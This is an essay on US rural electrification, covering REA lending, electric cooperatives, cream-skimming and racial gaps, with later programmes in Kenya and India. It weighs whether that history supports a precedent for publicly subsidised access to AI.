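# Rural electrification as a precedent for subsidised access to AI

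## Rural electrification, AI access and the argument from precedent

Rural electrification means building power lines to farms and small settlements and wiring the buildings there. In the United States, about one farm in nine had electricity from a power company's lines in 1935, and more than nine in ten had electricity by 1954. Between those dates, the federal government lent money for rural lines through the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which President Franklin Roosevelt created for the purpose.

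Some people who want governments to pay for access to AI cite the history of rural electrification. They argue, roughly, that the country once let rural people go without a very widely useful technology and shouldn't do so again. The strength of the comparison depends on who got electricity, who paid for it and who benefited, and on how similar a chatbot account is to a farmhouse's electrical connection.

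### Why most farms had no electricity

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in New York in September 1882 with 59 customers, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. A central station supplies many customers over shared wires, unlike a generator that serves a single farm. Electricity spread quickly in cities. By 1930 nearly nine in ten urban and nonfarm rural homes had it, compared with about one in ten farms, according to the Richmond Fed's *Electrifying Rural America* (2020).

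The main obstacle to rural electrification was money, not engineering. According to the Rural Electrification Administration's own history, *Rural Lines—USA* (revised 1981), engineers could transmit power 100 miles by 1915, and most farmers lived within 100 miles of a generating station. But utilities estimated that a rural line would cost as much as $2,000 a mile, and each mile had few customers to share the cost. Companies willing to extend a line usually asked farmers to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to build it, then charged them more for power than people paid in town.

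The companies also doubted that farmers would buy enough electricity. In 1923 their trade association set up a committee to investigate. The committee ran a six-mile line to 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota, and filled ten of the farmhouses with practically every electrical device available. Those households reported higher productivity and happier lives, but this is weaker evidence of demand than it sounds, because an ordinary farmer would have had to buy the devices. In 1935 an industry committee still told the government that rural electrification was "a social rather than an economic problem", and that very few farms needing power for major operations lacked it. At the time 89 percent of farms had no central-station service. Morris Cooke, the engineer who became the REA's first head, answered with a survey of the Mississippi Valley, which found that for every farm with electricity, seven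 had a car and four had a telephone.

Cooke's 1933 study for New York State's power authority also found that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed. The economic historian John Neufeld, whose work the Richmond Fed summarises, gives a different explanation. Utilities raced each other to claim cities in the 1920s, but by the 1930s large holding companies had absorbed many of them and there was little pressure to claim the countryside.

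These explanations have different implications for anyone using the history as a precedent. If farms were too expensive to serve, only a subsidy could have brought them electricity. If the companies overestimated the costs or saw no rival coming, then some of what the REA achieved came from cheaper methods and competition, and a government could have achieved that part with little subsidy.

### The REA and its cooperatives

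Roosevelt created the REA by executive order on May 11, 1935, with $100 million of unemployment-relief money. Cooke insisted that it lend the money rather than give it away. Few power companies applied, and those that did proposed rates that Cooke thought too high to consider. According to *Flip the Switch*, by the economists Kitchens and Fishback (2013), many others stayed away because they expected the agency's rate requirements to make projects unprofitable. The first four loans went to three cooperatives and one city.

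Congress turned that accident into policy with the Rural Electrification Act of May 1936, which set the agency up for ten years and required it to prefer public bodies and nonprofit associations as borrowers. The act defined "rural" as anywhere outside a town of more than 1,500 people and allowed loans for house wiring and appliances as well as power lines.

An electric cooperative is a utility that its customers own, with one vote each. Farmers already knew cooperatives as a way to buy seed and equipment, but the country had only 33 electric ones in 1930. To start one, a few local people signed up their neighbours for $5 each, incorporated, collected signed permission to cross each property, and convinced the REA that the project could repay its loan. Most states had no law for forming electric cooperatives, so the REA drafted one, and 23 states had passed it by 1940. About 90 percent of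 REA funds went to cooperatives, which mostly bought power wholesale and delivered it over their own lines.

### How fast farms got power

Counts of farm electrification measure slightly different things. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 1945) published industry figures for farms with central-station service. The Census of Agriculture's *Farm Facilities Roads and Farm Machinery* counted farm dwellings with electricity from any source, including home generators. For the 1950s, the best figures are the census ones in USDA's *Farmers and Farm Production in the United States*.

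| Date | Share of farms | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% | central-station service | USDA, 1945 |
| 1930 | 9.0% | central-station service | USDA, 1945 |
| 1935 | 10.9% | central-station service | USDA, 1945 |
| January 1940 | 26.2% | central-station service | USDA, 1945 |
| January 1944 | 41.9% | central-station service | USDA, 1945 |
| 1945 | 47.6% | any electricity in the dwelling | Census of Agriculture |
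| 1950 | 78.3% | farms reporting electricity | USDA, census tables |
| 1954 | 93.0% | farms reporting electricity | USDA, census tables |
| June 1957 | 95% | central-station service | Rural Electrification Administration |

The numbers vary by a few points depending on the definition. For 1940, the industry's figure is 26 percent, the census count of central-station service works out to 30 percent, and the count of dwellings with any electricity works out to 33 percent.

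Later accounts disagree by more than that about 1950. Kitchens and Fishback say that over 90 percent of farms had electricity by then, while the agency's history implies 84 percent in mid-1951. The census figure of 78.3 percent supports the agency's numbers and rules out "over 90 percent". The agency also gives just over 77 percent for June 1950 but 78 percent for a year earlier, so its figures are clearly estimates. The higher figure may come from a count of all homes. A 1951 New Zealand newspaper report, archived online in Papers Past, gives 94 percent as the share of all American homes, urban and rural, that had electric light in 1950.

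REA lines account for only part of the rise. By June 1944 they served 889,051 farm customers, while the number of farms with central-station service had grown by about 1.8 million since 1935, so power companies and other suppliers had connected at least half of the new farms. Some of these suppliers built because cooperatives were coming, and rushed lines into the best part of a district before a cooperative could reach it. The agency's effect was therefore larger than its own customer count, but the table doesn't show how much larger.

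### Coverage, connection and use

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy and that grows in value as they find new uses and adapt to it. By 1938 the REA had a list of more than 200 uses on the farm. Farmers lit their pig pens so that fewer piglets were trampled to death, and set blue light traps to draw moths away from artichokes. Neither a family signing up for a kitchen light nor the utility could have estimated the value of such uses in advance. This strengthens the case for subsidy, because early estimates of demand will tend to be too low. It also means that the benefits come slowly and depend on other things, since most uses need some complement, such as an appliance, credit to buy it with, the skill to run it or a market for what it produces.

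For the same reason, "access" is too loose a word, since it can mean coverage, connection or use. In 1940, a tenant family might live in a landlord's farmhouse with a power line running along the road outside. The family has coverage because supply reaches the area, but it has no connection because nobody has wired the house. Wiring a farm cost about $70 on average, and the tenant would be spending it on someone else's property. If the landlord pays, the family can draw current, but use still depends on how much it consumes and for what. A bulb in the kitchen and a milking machine in the barn run off the same connection but affect the family's income very differently.

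Many farmhouses near power lines had no electricity. According to the Census of Agriculture, 45.6 percent of farms lay within a quarter mile of a distribution line in 1940. A third of those farms (926,958) had no electricity in the dwelling or didn't answer the question. In 1945 the number was still 806,305. Researchers who study electrification in poorer countries today use the term "under-grid households" for homes that are close enough to a line to be connected cheaply but aren't connected.

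Use varied just as much. A survey of one project within a year of its lines going live found that 84 percent of members had bought electric irons and radios, 27 percent electric motors and 16 percent electric water pumps. Most first purchases were therefore for the house rather than the farm business. Average consumption on REA-financed lines was 50 kilowatt-hours a month at the end of 1939, and by mid-1951 the average farmer on those lines used 146.

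### What access to AI consists of

In late 2026 most people reach AI models over the internet from a phone or computer, so they first need a device and a data connection. The large chatbot companies offer free tiers, which limit how much a person can do or which models they can use, and sell monthly subscriptions that loosen these limits. Software developers and many businesses pay by the token, the unit of text by which providers measure and bill usage. The limits matter more than they did when chatbots only answered questions, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use a great many tokens.

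The terms coverage, connection and use apply fairly well to AI. Coverage means that an AI service and usable internet access are available where a person lives, connection means that the person has a device and an account, and use means the tokens they consume and what they consume them for. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) imagines a restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas, with a smartphone and a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. She has coverage and a connection but can't use the chatbot enough, whereas most farmers in 1935 had no electricity connection.

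### Who makes the comparison

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, uses the comparison to argue for public funding. He wants Congress to pay for a token floor, a minimum allowance of AI use for everyone. He cites rural electrification as a warning about delay. Rural Americans "waited decades", he writes, because of "poor policy choices", and then many of them waited again for broadband. He doesn't discuss the Rural Electrification Administration, its cost or its benefits to farmers.

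Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a different use for the comparison. At an infrastructure summit hosted by the investment firm BlackRock he described a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water" and people buy it from his company on a meter, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reported. That describes a way of selling AI, and it leaves open who would serve the customers not worth serving. Private utilities were already selling electricity on a meter in 1930, when nine farms in ten had none. (Altman has separately proposed giving every citizen a share of computing power, which is closer to Frazier's idea.)

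The analogy can also support other policies. When Altman returned to it in September 2026, the South African newspaper columnist Ridyard (2026) pointed out in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols. The REA has also served as a model before. Supporters of rural broadband have argued that electric cooperatives should provide it, and in 2018 federal regulators opened a broadband fund to them.

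### The precedent argument

Neither Frazier nor Altman spells out the full argument from rural electrification to subsidised AI. Put together so that the conclusion follows, it needs five premises:

1. Left to the market, a general-purpose technology reaches costly and poor places late.
2. Staged subsidy can reach those places at a bearable public cost.
3. The people it connects gain from the connection.
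4. The gains go to the underserved people themselves, and being late is costly to them.
5. AI access resembles a grid connection in the respects that made the first four premises true.

The conclusion is that governments should subsidise access to AI in stages.

Frazier asserts the first premise and the part of the fourth about the harm from delay. He doesn't argue for the second and third as historical claims, and he takes the fifth for granted. This version of the argument is therefore more demanding than his, and I think it is also fairer to the idea because it shows where evidence could support it.

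Each premise can fail even if the others hold. If companies quickly bring cheap AI to poor places without help, there is no gap for a subsidy to close, however well the REA worked. A programme might connect everyone at low cost without raising their incomes. Or incomes might rise, but for people other than those the programme was meant to help. When a power line makes a farm more productive, the price of the land tends to rise, which benefits the owner even if a tenant does the work. Economists call this capitalisation, and it is the main reason for listing "people gain" and "the right people gain" as separate claims.

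The third premise is also ambiguous about what counts as a gain. The REA estimated that piped water could save an average family more than 300 hours of fetching and carrying a year, along with 350 miles of walking. That is a large improvement in someone's life even if the farm earns no more money. Frazier promises both kinds of gain from AI, in productivity and in things like legal self-defence, but evidence for one kind isn't evidence for the other.

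### What one case can prove

The American experience shows that public lending can bring a costly network to poor and scattered customers. In 1935 the utilities argued that farm incomes would have to rise before farmers could afford service. Twenty years later nearly every farm had electricity, and borrowers had repaid almost all of the loans that had fallen due.

It is much harder to show that the lending caused the result. The share of farms with central-station service nearly tripled between 1925 and 1930, before the REA existed, and then almost stalled in the Depression, so some of the rise after 1935 must be recovery. Comparing counties that received REA loans with counties that didn't helps, and Kitchens and Fishback do this. But they still have to correct for the agency's tendency to lend to projects near existing lines, where costs were already lower.

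Farm telephones offer another rough check. The share of farms with a telephone fell from 38.7 percent in 1920 to 25 percent in 1940, and Congress didn't authorise REA loans for telephones until 1949. So while subsidised electricity was spreading, unsubsidised telephone service was shrinking in the same places. The Depression explains part of the decline, and telephones differ from power lines, but the pattern counts in favour of the first premise.

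Farms don't always get electricity decades after everyone else. In 1935, when fewer than 11 percent of American farms had service, the figure was 85 percent in Denmark, 90 percent in Germany, 95 percent in France and practically 100 percent in Holland, according to USDA. The department was arguing for a bigger programme and had reason to choose unflattering comparisons, but selective quotation is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The length of the American delay was partly due to conditions in the United States. Population density must be one of them, and public policy may be another.

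The argument also has a selection problem. People cite the REA because it succeeded, but a fair test of staged subsidy would include programmes that disappointed, so the later evidence from Kenya, India, South Africa and Brazil matters. Evidence from more countries still wouldn't test the fifth premise, because it is a claim about AI. Testing that premise requires evidence on what AI costs to supply, who already has it and what they do with it.

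## Who was connected first

The first premise of the precedent argument is that the market, left alone, is late to bring a general-purpose technology to places that are poor and costly to serve. American electricity roughly fits this, since most cities had it decades before most farms. But poverty and the cost of service don't always go together. A poor family on a crowded road can be cheap to reach, while a rich rancher thirty miles from town may be very expensive. How much a subsidy helps the poorest people depends a lot on whether they wait because they are costly to reach or because they are poor.

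### Farms that had power before 1935

In 1921 someone at General Electric drew a map of the United States that sized each state by how many of its people had central-station electricity. New York took up about a fifth of the map, Massachusetts and Illinois together took up another fifth, and the prairie states were slivers. RE Magazine, which covers the electric cooperatives, reports that 57.3 percent of Americans had electricity at the time, compared with 97.8 percent of people in Massachusetts. Massachusetts has never had an electric cooperative, probably because almost everyone there already had electricity.

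Robert Beall, an economist at the REA, wrote in 1940 that the farmers who had service before the agency existed lived either along the main highways out of cities, where there were plenty of neighbours, or in districts where farming needed a lot of power straight away. The second group included irrigated land in California and large dairy and poultry farms. Elsewhere, companies rarely ran a line more than a mile or two past the edge of town, and they estimated the profit from each farm on the route before they built.

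Even the low official figures may overstate how many farms the companies served. Harry Slattery, who ran the REA from 1939 to 1944, thought the true share in the early 1920s was closer to 1 percent than the usual 2 or 3, because big irrigation and drainage projects used more than half of the power.

The poorest states were far behind. Morris (2011) reports in *The Rural Electrification of Northeast Mississippi* that only 1.5 percent of Mississippi's farm homes had electric light in 1930, the lowest share in the country. By 1940 the number of farm homes with electric light there had risen nearly sixfold, from 4,792 to 27,670, but that was still only about 9 percent if the total number of farm homes stayed about the same. In the same year, 37 percent of farms in Indiana had electricity, 42 percent in Ohio and 57 percent in Washington State. Five years of federal lending had raised the numbers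 nearly everywhere, but the same states were still ahead.

### Cream-skimming and area coverage

A power line that costs $2,000 a mile works out to $250 per farm on a road with eight farms to the mile, and $1,000 per farm on a road with two. A company that can pick its customers will build along the first road and leave out the second. USDA called this "skimming the cream". In its 1945 plan for rural electrification after the war, it complained that companies had served farms near highways, in dense areas or with large immediate loads, and had ignored the rest.

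Cream-skimming also makes it harder for anyone else to serve the remaining farms. Suppose a district has five miles of highway with five farms to the mile, and five miles of side road with one farm to the mile. That makes 30 farms on ten miles, or three to the mile, which was roughly the density the REA required for a loan. If a company takes the 25 highway farms, the other five have to support five miles of line, and the district no longer qualifies. This is why the cooperatives were so bitter about companies that built just ahead of them.

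The REA responded with area coverage, a rule that a supplier must serve a whole district, including customers who were costly to serve. USDA argued that the dense parts of a district could offset the sparse parts, keeping the average cost low enough for everyone, and that it was cheaper to build a whole system at once than to add farms one at a time.

USDA said that area coverage would bring reasonable rates to nearly everyone without subsidies, by which it meant Treasury grants. But if everyone in a district pays the same rate, the farmers on the crowded road pay more than it costs to serve them and those on the side road pay less. Utility executives had objected to this kind of cross-subsidy, so they disagreed with the REA about fairness as well as costs. The historian Richard Hirsh, quoted by the cooperatives' trade association, NRECA, writes that the executives didn't think it reasonable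 to "force one group of customers to subsidize another".

In the 1930s area coverage was more a goal than a requirement. Cooperatives had debts to repay, and they too left out farms that were far from the main line or had too few neighbours willing to join. The Rural Electrification Administration tells of a Georgia farmer who offered his $5 membership fee and was told that a line to his house would cost him another $165. He moved the house closer to the line for $50 instead, and returned a week later with the $5 fee.

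After Congress made the loan terms easier in 1944, cooperatives in settled states went back to connect the farms they had missed, and lines reached the Dakotas and the ranches of Montana for the first time.

USDA estimates suggest that the last rural homes to get power weren't especially expensive to connect. In 1945 the department put the cost of lines to the 5.4 million rural homes still without power, excluding the suburbs, at about $1.6 billion. It thought suppliers could reach 3.66 million of them within five years for $1.04 billion, or $285 each. That leaves about $320 each for the rest, roughly an eighth more. The REA, which prepared the estimates, wanted the programme, used pre-war prices and assumed that suppliers would build area by area. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, many of these families were waiting because of how suppliers had drawn their routes, not because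 their homes were too remote.

### Were the companies already on their way?

Hirsh (2022), in *Powering American Farms*, disputes the usual story that power companies ignored farmers until Roosevelt stepped in. He argues that utility managers at first thought farm service made no economic sense, but came to see farmers as worthwhile customers over the 1920s and early 1930s. They changed their minds largely because agricultural engineers at the state colleges showed them uses of electricity that made money for both farmers and companies.

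The American Conservative, retelling Hirsh's case, gives much of the credit to Grover Neff, a Wisconsin power company manager. Neff saw a business opportunity, a moral duty and some good publicity in farm service, and he persuaded the industry to set up the committee that ran the Red Wing trial. Similar committees followed in the states. In Texas the agricultural engineering department of the state's A&M college ran one into the 1950s. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Rural Electrification in Texas* (2014) credits egg refrigeration with helping commercial poultry farming to develop, because eggs from Texas farms could now reach the cities. Work like this taught farmers what electricity was good for, and the REA benefited from it later. (A lot of it took place at public colleges, so the private effort had some public help.)

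The companies also built a great deal. According to Virginia Tech's page on *Powering American Farms*, private firms connected more farms than the REA did until 1950. The figures for 1944 fit this, since REA borrowers then served only about a third of the farms that had power. North Carolina has an unusually clear breakdown, from the chairman of its state electrification authority, Bagley (1939), in *Farmers are Power-Minded*:

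| Builder, North Carolina, 1935 to early 1939 | Miles of line | Spending or loans | Per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies | 6,876 | $6,530,341 | $950 |
| REA-financed cooperatives | 3,520 | $3,744,450 | $1,064 |
| Town-owned utilities | 1,165 | $856,940 | $736 |

The companies built about 60 percent of the new line. They seem to have built it slightly more cheaply than the cooperatives, but the loans may have covered things other than line, so the last column is weak evidence of this.

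The timing weakens Hirsh's case. After half a century of commercial electricity, only 11,558 North Carolina farms had service when this building began, but four years later 62,206 did. The companies built those 6,876 miles after the federal government had started lending to their rivals, and USDA says the cooperatives' example also led most of them to relax their terms for farmers. Their actions are therefore weak evidence of what they would have done without that pressure.

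Casey Cater, reviewing the book in the *Indiana Magazine of History*, is convinced by Hirsh's main point that companies didn't wholly ignore farms before the New Deal. But he thinks Hirsh too often believes the industry's promoters and relies on trade publications and studies that utilities paid for. Hirsh himself reports that utilities spent very little on rural electrification before 1935. Hirsh also thinks a strong movement for publicly owned power first pushed them to consider farmers in the early 1920s. If so, even the early private effort was partly a response to politics. Glaser (2023), another reviewer, welcomes the book because it adds to a thin literature and corrects the idea that the government alone electrified the farms.

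The first premise says only that companies were late to serve farmers, and 10.9 percent of farms after 53 years is late by any standard. Advocates of subsidised AI can cite the history as evidence of that delay, but Hirsh's evidence rules out the stronger claim that companies would never have served farmers. It is harder to tell how much of the later speed came from the subsidy and how much from the threat of a competitor, though Hirsh's work suggests that the threat mattered more.

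Farmers themselves became the power companies' competitor, which wasn't obvious at the time. Morris Cooke at the REA expected power companies to do 90 percent of the work because he thought running a utility was too complicated for rural people. Instead, cooperatives took about 90 percent of the loans.

### How the REA chose its projects

The REA had far more applications than money and needed its loans back, so it chose projects that could repay them out of their customers' electricity bills. Kitchens and Fishback describe a typical project, which borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers. Three-quarters of these were farms, and the rest were schools, churches and shops. That works out at 3.2 customers and $920 a mile, or just under $290 of line per customer. At the old price of $2,000 a mile, a project would have needed seven customers a mile to match that cost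 per customer. Cheaper construction thus did a lot to widen the range of places the REA could serve.

Density also affected what each family had to pay. Under one North Carolina scheme, every customer on a new line paid a minimum monthly charge, set so that a year of charges would cover a fifth of the line's cost. On a line costing $1,000 a mile, the minimum would be about $2.80 a month each with six customers to the mile and about $5.60 with three, even if the families on the sparser line used no more electricity.

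The next test was the wholesale price of power. Buying power made up about 75 percent of borrowers' spending, so a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour could decide whether a project was sound. The REA looked for a price of about one cent. If a cooperative couldn't get that price, the agency might lend it money for a small generating station, usually diesel, but these stations accounted for only 3.7 percent of the loans. So in most places farmers needed an existing supplier to sell them power cheaply, and that supplier could be the same company that had declined to serve them. Districts near the new federal dams had a large advantage. USDA reports that cooperatives in the Tennessee Valley paid little more than half the national average for wholesale power.

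Distance from the grid also mattered, because power lines lose electricity as heat along their length. In 1935 suppliers' distribution losses were between 10 and 40 percent of the power they sold. Kitchens and Fishback used a 1935 map to measure how far 1,377 counties were from the nearest generating station and the nearest transmission line. Each county had fewer than 20,000 people, and most were in the South and Midwest. Counties further away received less in loans. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) in distance to a generating station was associated with a decrease of 0.12 standard deviations in lending per farm. For distance to a transmission line, the decrease was 0.079 standard deviations.

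But the two distances together explained only 3.3 percent of the variation in lending, which fits poorly with the paper's view that the cost of distribution mainly determined where loans went. This may partly be because distance is a poor proxy for that cost. The 1935 map leaves out the New Deal dams, and two counties equally far from a power station can differ a lot in how close together their farms are and in what the local company charges for wholesale power. Cost may well have mattered more than 3.3 percent suggests, but other factors could still explain much of the variation.

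REA loans reached fairly poor rural counties. In the counties that received them, the average farm had about a quarter of the acreage of farms in the other counties and produced less. Shops sold less per person, and shop and factory workers earned less. Small farms sit close together, which makes them cheaper to connect, so a lender looking for cheap customers could end up in fairly poor places. Kitchens and Fishback also found no sign, after allowing for the counties' other characteristics, that the loans had gone to counties that were already pulling ahead in the 1920s.

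### Farmers had to apply

The regression omits whether anyone in the county could put together an application. No central plan would eventually connect everyone, and USDA told its readers in 1945 that "the only way a farmer can get electric high-line service" is "by going after it".

To apply, a group had to sign up members, get permission to cross their land, and have a lawyer, a project engineer, an accurate map, and talks under way with a wholesale supplier. According to the Rural Electrification Administration, the organisers were usually a few unpaid local people, one of whom said his wife often drove the tractor while he stopped to talk to farmers. In one western state, ten men at a kitchen table marked members' homes on county road maps and drew the lines to reach as many other homes as they could. They then went out in pairs to persuade the families along the route.

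Some places were much harder to organise than others. Many farming cooperatives had failed in the 1920s, so people were wary of joining another. Power companies sent representatives to early meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen to farmers if the project failed. Members risked only their $5 fee, but that was a substantial sum. An organiser in South Carolina said $5 "looked as big as a tabletop in 1939", and he sometimes took $2 in cash and a note for the other $3. Cooperatives often had no legal power to run a line across someone's land without consent, so collecting signatures took a long time in districts with many absentee owners.

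The REA tried to make all this easier. Its staff came to farm meetings with the county extension agents, the government's farm advisers, and explained the steps, checked the wholesale contracts and trained the managers. But the agency helped only people who asked. A district without a few confident farmers who had time to spare could be close to a power line and still get nothing. This probably accounts for a good part of the unexplained 97 percent, but Kitchens and Fishback had no measure of it, so their figures can't show how much.

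### Race and tenure

In the South, the ability to apply depended heavily on race, because it depended on land. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944) reports that 42.4 percent of white agricultural workers in the region owned or managed a farm in 1930, compared with 13.1 percent of Black workers. Another 28.2 percent of Black workers were croppers, who worked a landlord's fields for a share of the crop, and 36.7 percent were wage labourers. A cropper couldn't grant a right of way and, like any tenant, had little reason to pay for wiring. Even under lending rules that never mentioned race, most Black families would have been connected later.

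Planners also used race directly. *Power for All* (Harrison, 2014) follows the power lines out of the towns of eastern North Carolina and argues that control over the electricity supply helped shape racial inequalities that persist there. Harrison, a geographer, has also used archives to reconstruct the state's 1934 Rural Electrification Survey, which estimated how much electricity rural people would use and where lines should go. The planners adjusted their estimates partly by race, using a "correction factor", a table that gave the groups in the survey letter grades from A to D.

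The correction factor dealt with a problem for a segregated state. Each house that joined a power line made it cheaper for the others along the road, so leaving Black families out would have cost white families money. By grading households, planners could keep Black families on the map while weighting their expected demand differently. Planners used expected demand to decide where to build, so a low grade could in principle have sent a line down another road. Nobody has established how much the survey influenced where the lines went, so it is not known whether this happened.

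Local control also made it possible for prejudice to influence who got power first. Harrison (2013), in *The historical–geographical construction of power*, describes how the ruling elite in the South bent New Deal programmes to fit existing social relations. In one case, local governments stopped federal welfare payments in the summer so that planters would have workers for planting and harvest. REA loans also went through local bodies. Pace (1984), in *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated*, reported on a two-year study of twelve Southern states by the Southern Regional Council. It found that only 2 percent of electric cooperative board members were Black, compared with about 24 percent of people in the areas they served. This is not direct evidence of who got power in 1938, but it would be surprising if Black farmers had had more say in the cooperatives' first routes than they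 had on the boards nearly fifty years later.

The most direct way to measure the racial gap is to compare the shares of Black and white farm homes that had electricity, counting owners and tenants separately. A special report in the *United States census of agriculture, 1945* breaks down the facilities in farm dwellings by the colour and tenure of the farmer, and any firm claim about the size of the gap should start there. Ownership figures and cooperative boards can show why a gap is likely, but not how large it was.

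### Political influence

Congress tried to keep politics out of the choice of projects. The 1936 act required the REA to be nonpartisan and provided for $40 million a year in loans, to be divided among the states.

Northeast Mississippi shows how a politician could still help his own district. Its congressman, John Rankin, was one of the two keenest supporters of rural electrification in Congress. In 1934 Tupelo, in his district, became the first town to buy power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that was building dams in the region. Morris attributes this to Rankin's position. In January of that year Rankin had arranged the meeting in Corinth that set up the Alcorn County Electric Power Association. It was the government's first trial of the electric cooperative model. Other electric cooperatives already existed, although Morris calls it the first in the United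 States. The association borrowed $114,632, which officials expected it to repay in thirteen years. Within a year it was clear that repayment would take less than half that time.

It's hard to tell how much of this was Rankin's doing. Tupelo was close to the Wilson Dam, which had cheap power ready to sell. Officials also had a good reason to pick Alcorn County, a cotton county with many tenants and sharecroppers, because they believed that a cooperative that worked there could work anywhere. The district was poor and in the state with the fewest electrified farm homes, so in this instance political favour helped poor people get electricity sooner. One district can't show how often that happened, or how often political favour made poor people wait longer.

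### Later rules in India and Kenya

Later programmes replaced the REA's applications with rules that officials could apply from an office. India's national programme, which began in 2005, at first took only villages with a settlement of at least 300 people, and later lowered the cut-off to 100. A rule like this is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at filling in forms. But it is a rule about cost, since a larger village spreads the price of a line and a transformer over more homes. It puts the smallest hamlets last whether or not they are the poorest, and it doesn't determine which houses in an eligible village get connected. (The cut-off was also useful to economists, who could compare villages just above and just below it.)

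Kenya connected public buildings first. A 2006 law set up a Rural Electrification Authority, which gave priority to markets, secondary schools and health clinics. Most people in the crowded parts of the country were thought to live within walking distance of several of these, so connecting them would also bring the grid close to people's homes. In 2003 only 285 public secondary schools had electricity. By the authority's own count, 22,860 of 26,070 rural public facilities, or 88 percent, had it by July 2013.

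In *Barriers to Electrification for "Under Grid" Households in Rural Kenya*, Lee, Brewer and colleagues (2014) measured how many households near transformers had electricity. They randomly chose 150 transformers in two western counties, spaced at least a mile apart. In late 2013, survey teams mapped every building within 600 metres of each transformer, over 20,000 in all, and noted whether it had a visible electricity connection. Only 5.5 percent of households were connected. Even around the oldest transformers, which had received funding about five years earlier, the figure was 8.9 percent. Of the 12,386 households without a connection, 47 percent were within 200 metres of a low-voltage line, and these are the "under grid" households of the paper's title.

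Money seems to have been the main obstacle. A connection cost $412, in a country where average income per person was about $1,730 a year even after adjusting for local prices. Walls of brick, cement or stone, a rough sign of wealth, predicted a connection much better than distance from the transformer did. Yet fewer than 30 percent of the better-built homes were connected. In a smaller sample of 265 unconnected households, 55 percent said they would connect if the price fell by 30 percent. People often overstate what they would buy, so the real response could be much smaller.

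The scheme was very expensive for what it delivered because so few buildings were connected. The typical investment was $2,427 per connected building, and Lee and colleagues calculate that it would have been $210 if every building had joined. They also estimate that a line to a single house 200 metres away costs $1,940, compared with $1,021 each if two neighbours join together and $409 each if six do. A programme that waits for families to come forward one at a time therefore pays the most for each connection, which is the same argument USDA made for area coverage.

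American farms near a line were much more likely to use it. In North Carolina in 1939, Bagley counted 78,906 farms with electricity available and 62,206 connected, so about one in five was unconnected. In the Kenyan communities, the figure was about nineteen in twenty. American farmers were far richer, even in the Depression, and that must be much of the reason. But the order in which customers were signed up and lines were built probably mattered as well. An American cooperative had to find its customers before it could borrow the money for a line, whereas Kenya built lines to schools and hoped that the neighbours would follow. The American method left out places that couldn't organise, and took lines to places where people had already agreed to use them.

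Kenya's method also left room for political favouritism, because the local Constituency Development Fund, which handles public money for a single parliamentary constituency, nominated each project. The study didn't examine whether any favouritism occurred.

### What the order of work did to the poorest

Serving the cheapest customers first connects more people on a limited budget. It wasn't always bad for the poor, since the REA's early loans went to counties of small, closely packed farms where many people had very little money. Poor people who lived far apart waited longer, and could wait longer still if a company had already taken the best customers nearby.

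Almost no electrification programme has tried to connect the neediest first. Alcorn County came closest, and it had a federal dam nearby. Lenders struggle to do this because the neediest customers are the least likely to repay, so a programme that put them first would have to give money away. Kenya's priority for schools and clinics looks like a compromise. Poor families got some use out of electricity because their children could study under the school's lights and patients could use the clinic, but most still had no connection at home.

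Covering a whole area at once most helped people in places that were expensive to connect. Once a cooperative had to serve its entire district, the revenue from a farm at the end of a bad road no longer had to cover the cost of its own line. But this works only if enough customers are cheap to connect and can share the cost. A district that is thinly settled throughout has no such customers, so it needs outside help.

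The area coverage rule also didn't extend to household wiring. It required a cooperative to run a line to every farm in its district, but nobody had to wire a sharecropper's house in Mississippi, and many landlords didn't. By 1945, loans for wiring and appliances made up less than 3 percent of the REA's lending.

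## How lines were financed and who paid

Between 1935 and 1939 the REA lent the equivalent of 0.3 percent of GDP, according to Kitchens and Fishback, and its borrowers repaid nearly all of it. This is the best evidence for the second premise of the precedent argument, that staged subsidy can reach places that are expensive to serve at a bearable public cost. But the REA had advantages that many later programmes lacked. Its lines cost much less than the power companies had estimated, and its customers paid their bills.

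### From application to repayment

The contract for wholesale power was often the hardest part of an application, since the seller was usually a large company and the buyer was a cooperative that had no lines yet. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) wrote standard contracts that left out the clauses most likely to ruin a new cooperative. It could also offer to finance a competing power station, and the REA's history claims that just suggesting this was sometimes enough to lower the price.

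The main loan paid for the lines and ran for 25 years. Its interest rate, tied to what the government paid on long-term bonds, was between 2.69 and 3 percent in the early years, when most loans of this kind cost 6 percent. The electrical equipment served as security, so farmers couldn't lose their land if the cooperative failed, although the Richmond Fed notes that many feared they would.

Separate loans, repayable over five years, helped members wire their houses. The REA also set up a group wiring plan, which cut the average cost from $70 to about $55.

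Farmers contributed much more than the $5 membership fee. The agency wouldn't let cooperatives use loan money to buy rights of way from their own members, so members let the lines cross their land for free. By 1941 cooperatives had collected more than a million signed permissions. Most cooperatives also had members read their own meters, which reduced the staff they needed. At harvest, thousands of farmers deposited $30 to $60 toward future bills. One short-staffed cooperative had to ask its members to stop paying before their statements arrived.

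The cooperative used the money from electricity bills to pay its power supplier, its running costs and the instalments on the loan. It was a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to pay.

### Cheaper lines

Before the REA, a mile of rural line cost between $1,500 and $2,000. The agency's first nine finished projects averaged $941 a mile, and by 1939 the average was under $825. (Kitchens and Fishback put the fall at $2,000 to $850.)

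Most of the saving came from using less material. Stronger wire could span longer gaps, so a mile of line needed about 18 poles instead of 30. Engineers left the crossarms off single-phase lines, the simple kind that most farms needed, and standardised the hardware. Crews worked like an assembly line. A truck drove slowly along the route while a boy in the back threw out a stake every 300 feet, and separate crews followed to dig the holes, set the poles and string the wire. On a good day a contractor could build three miles of line per crew.

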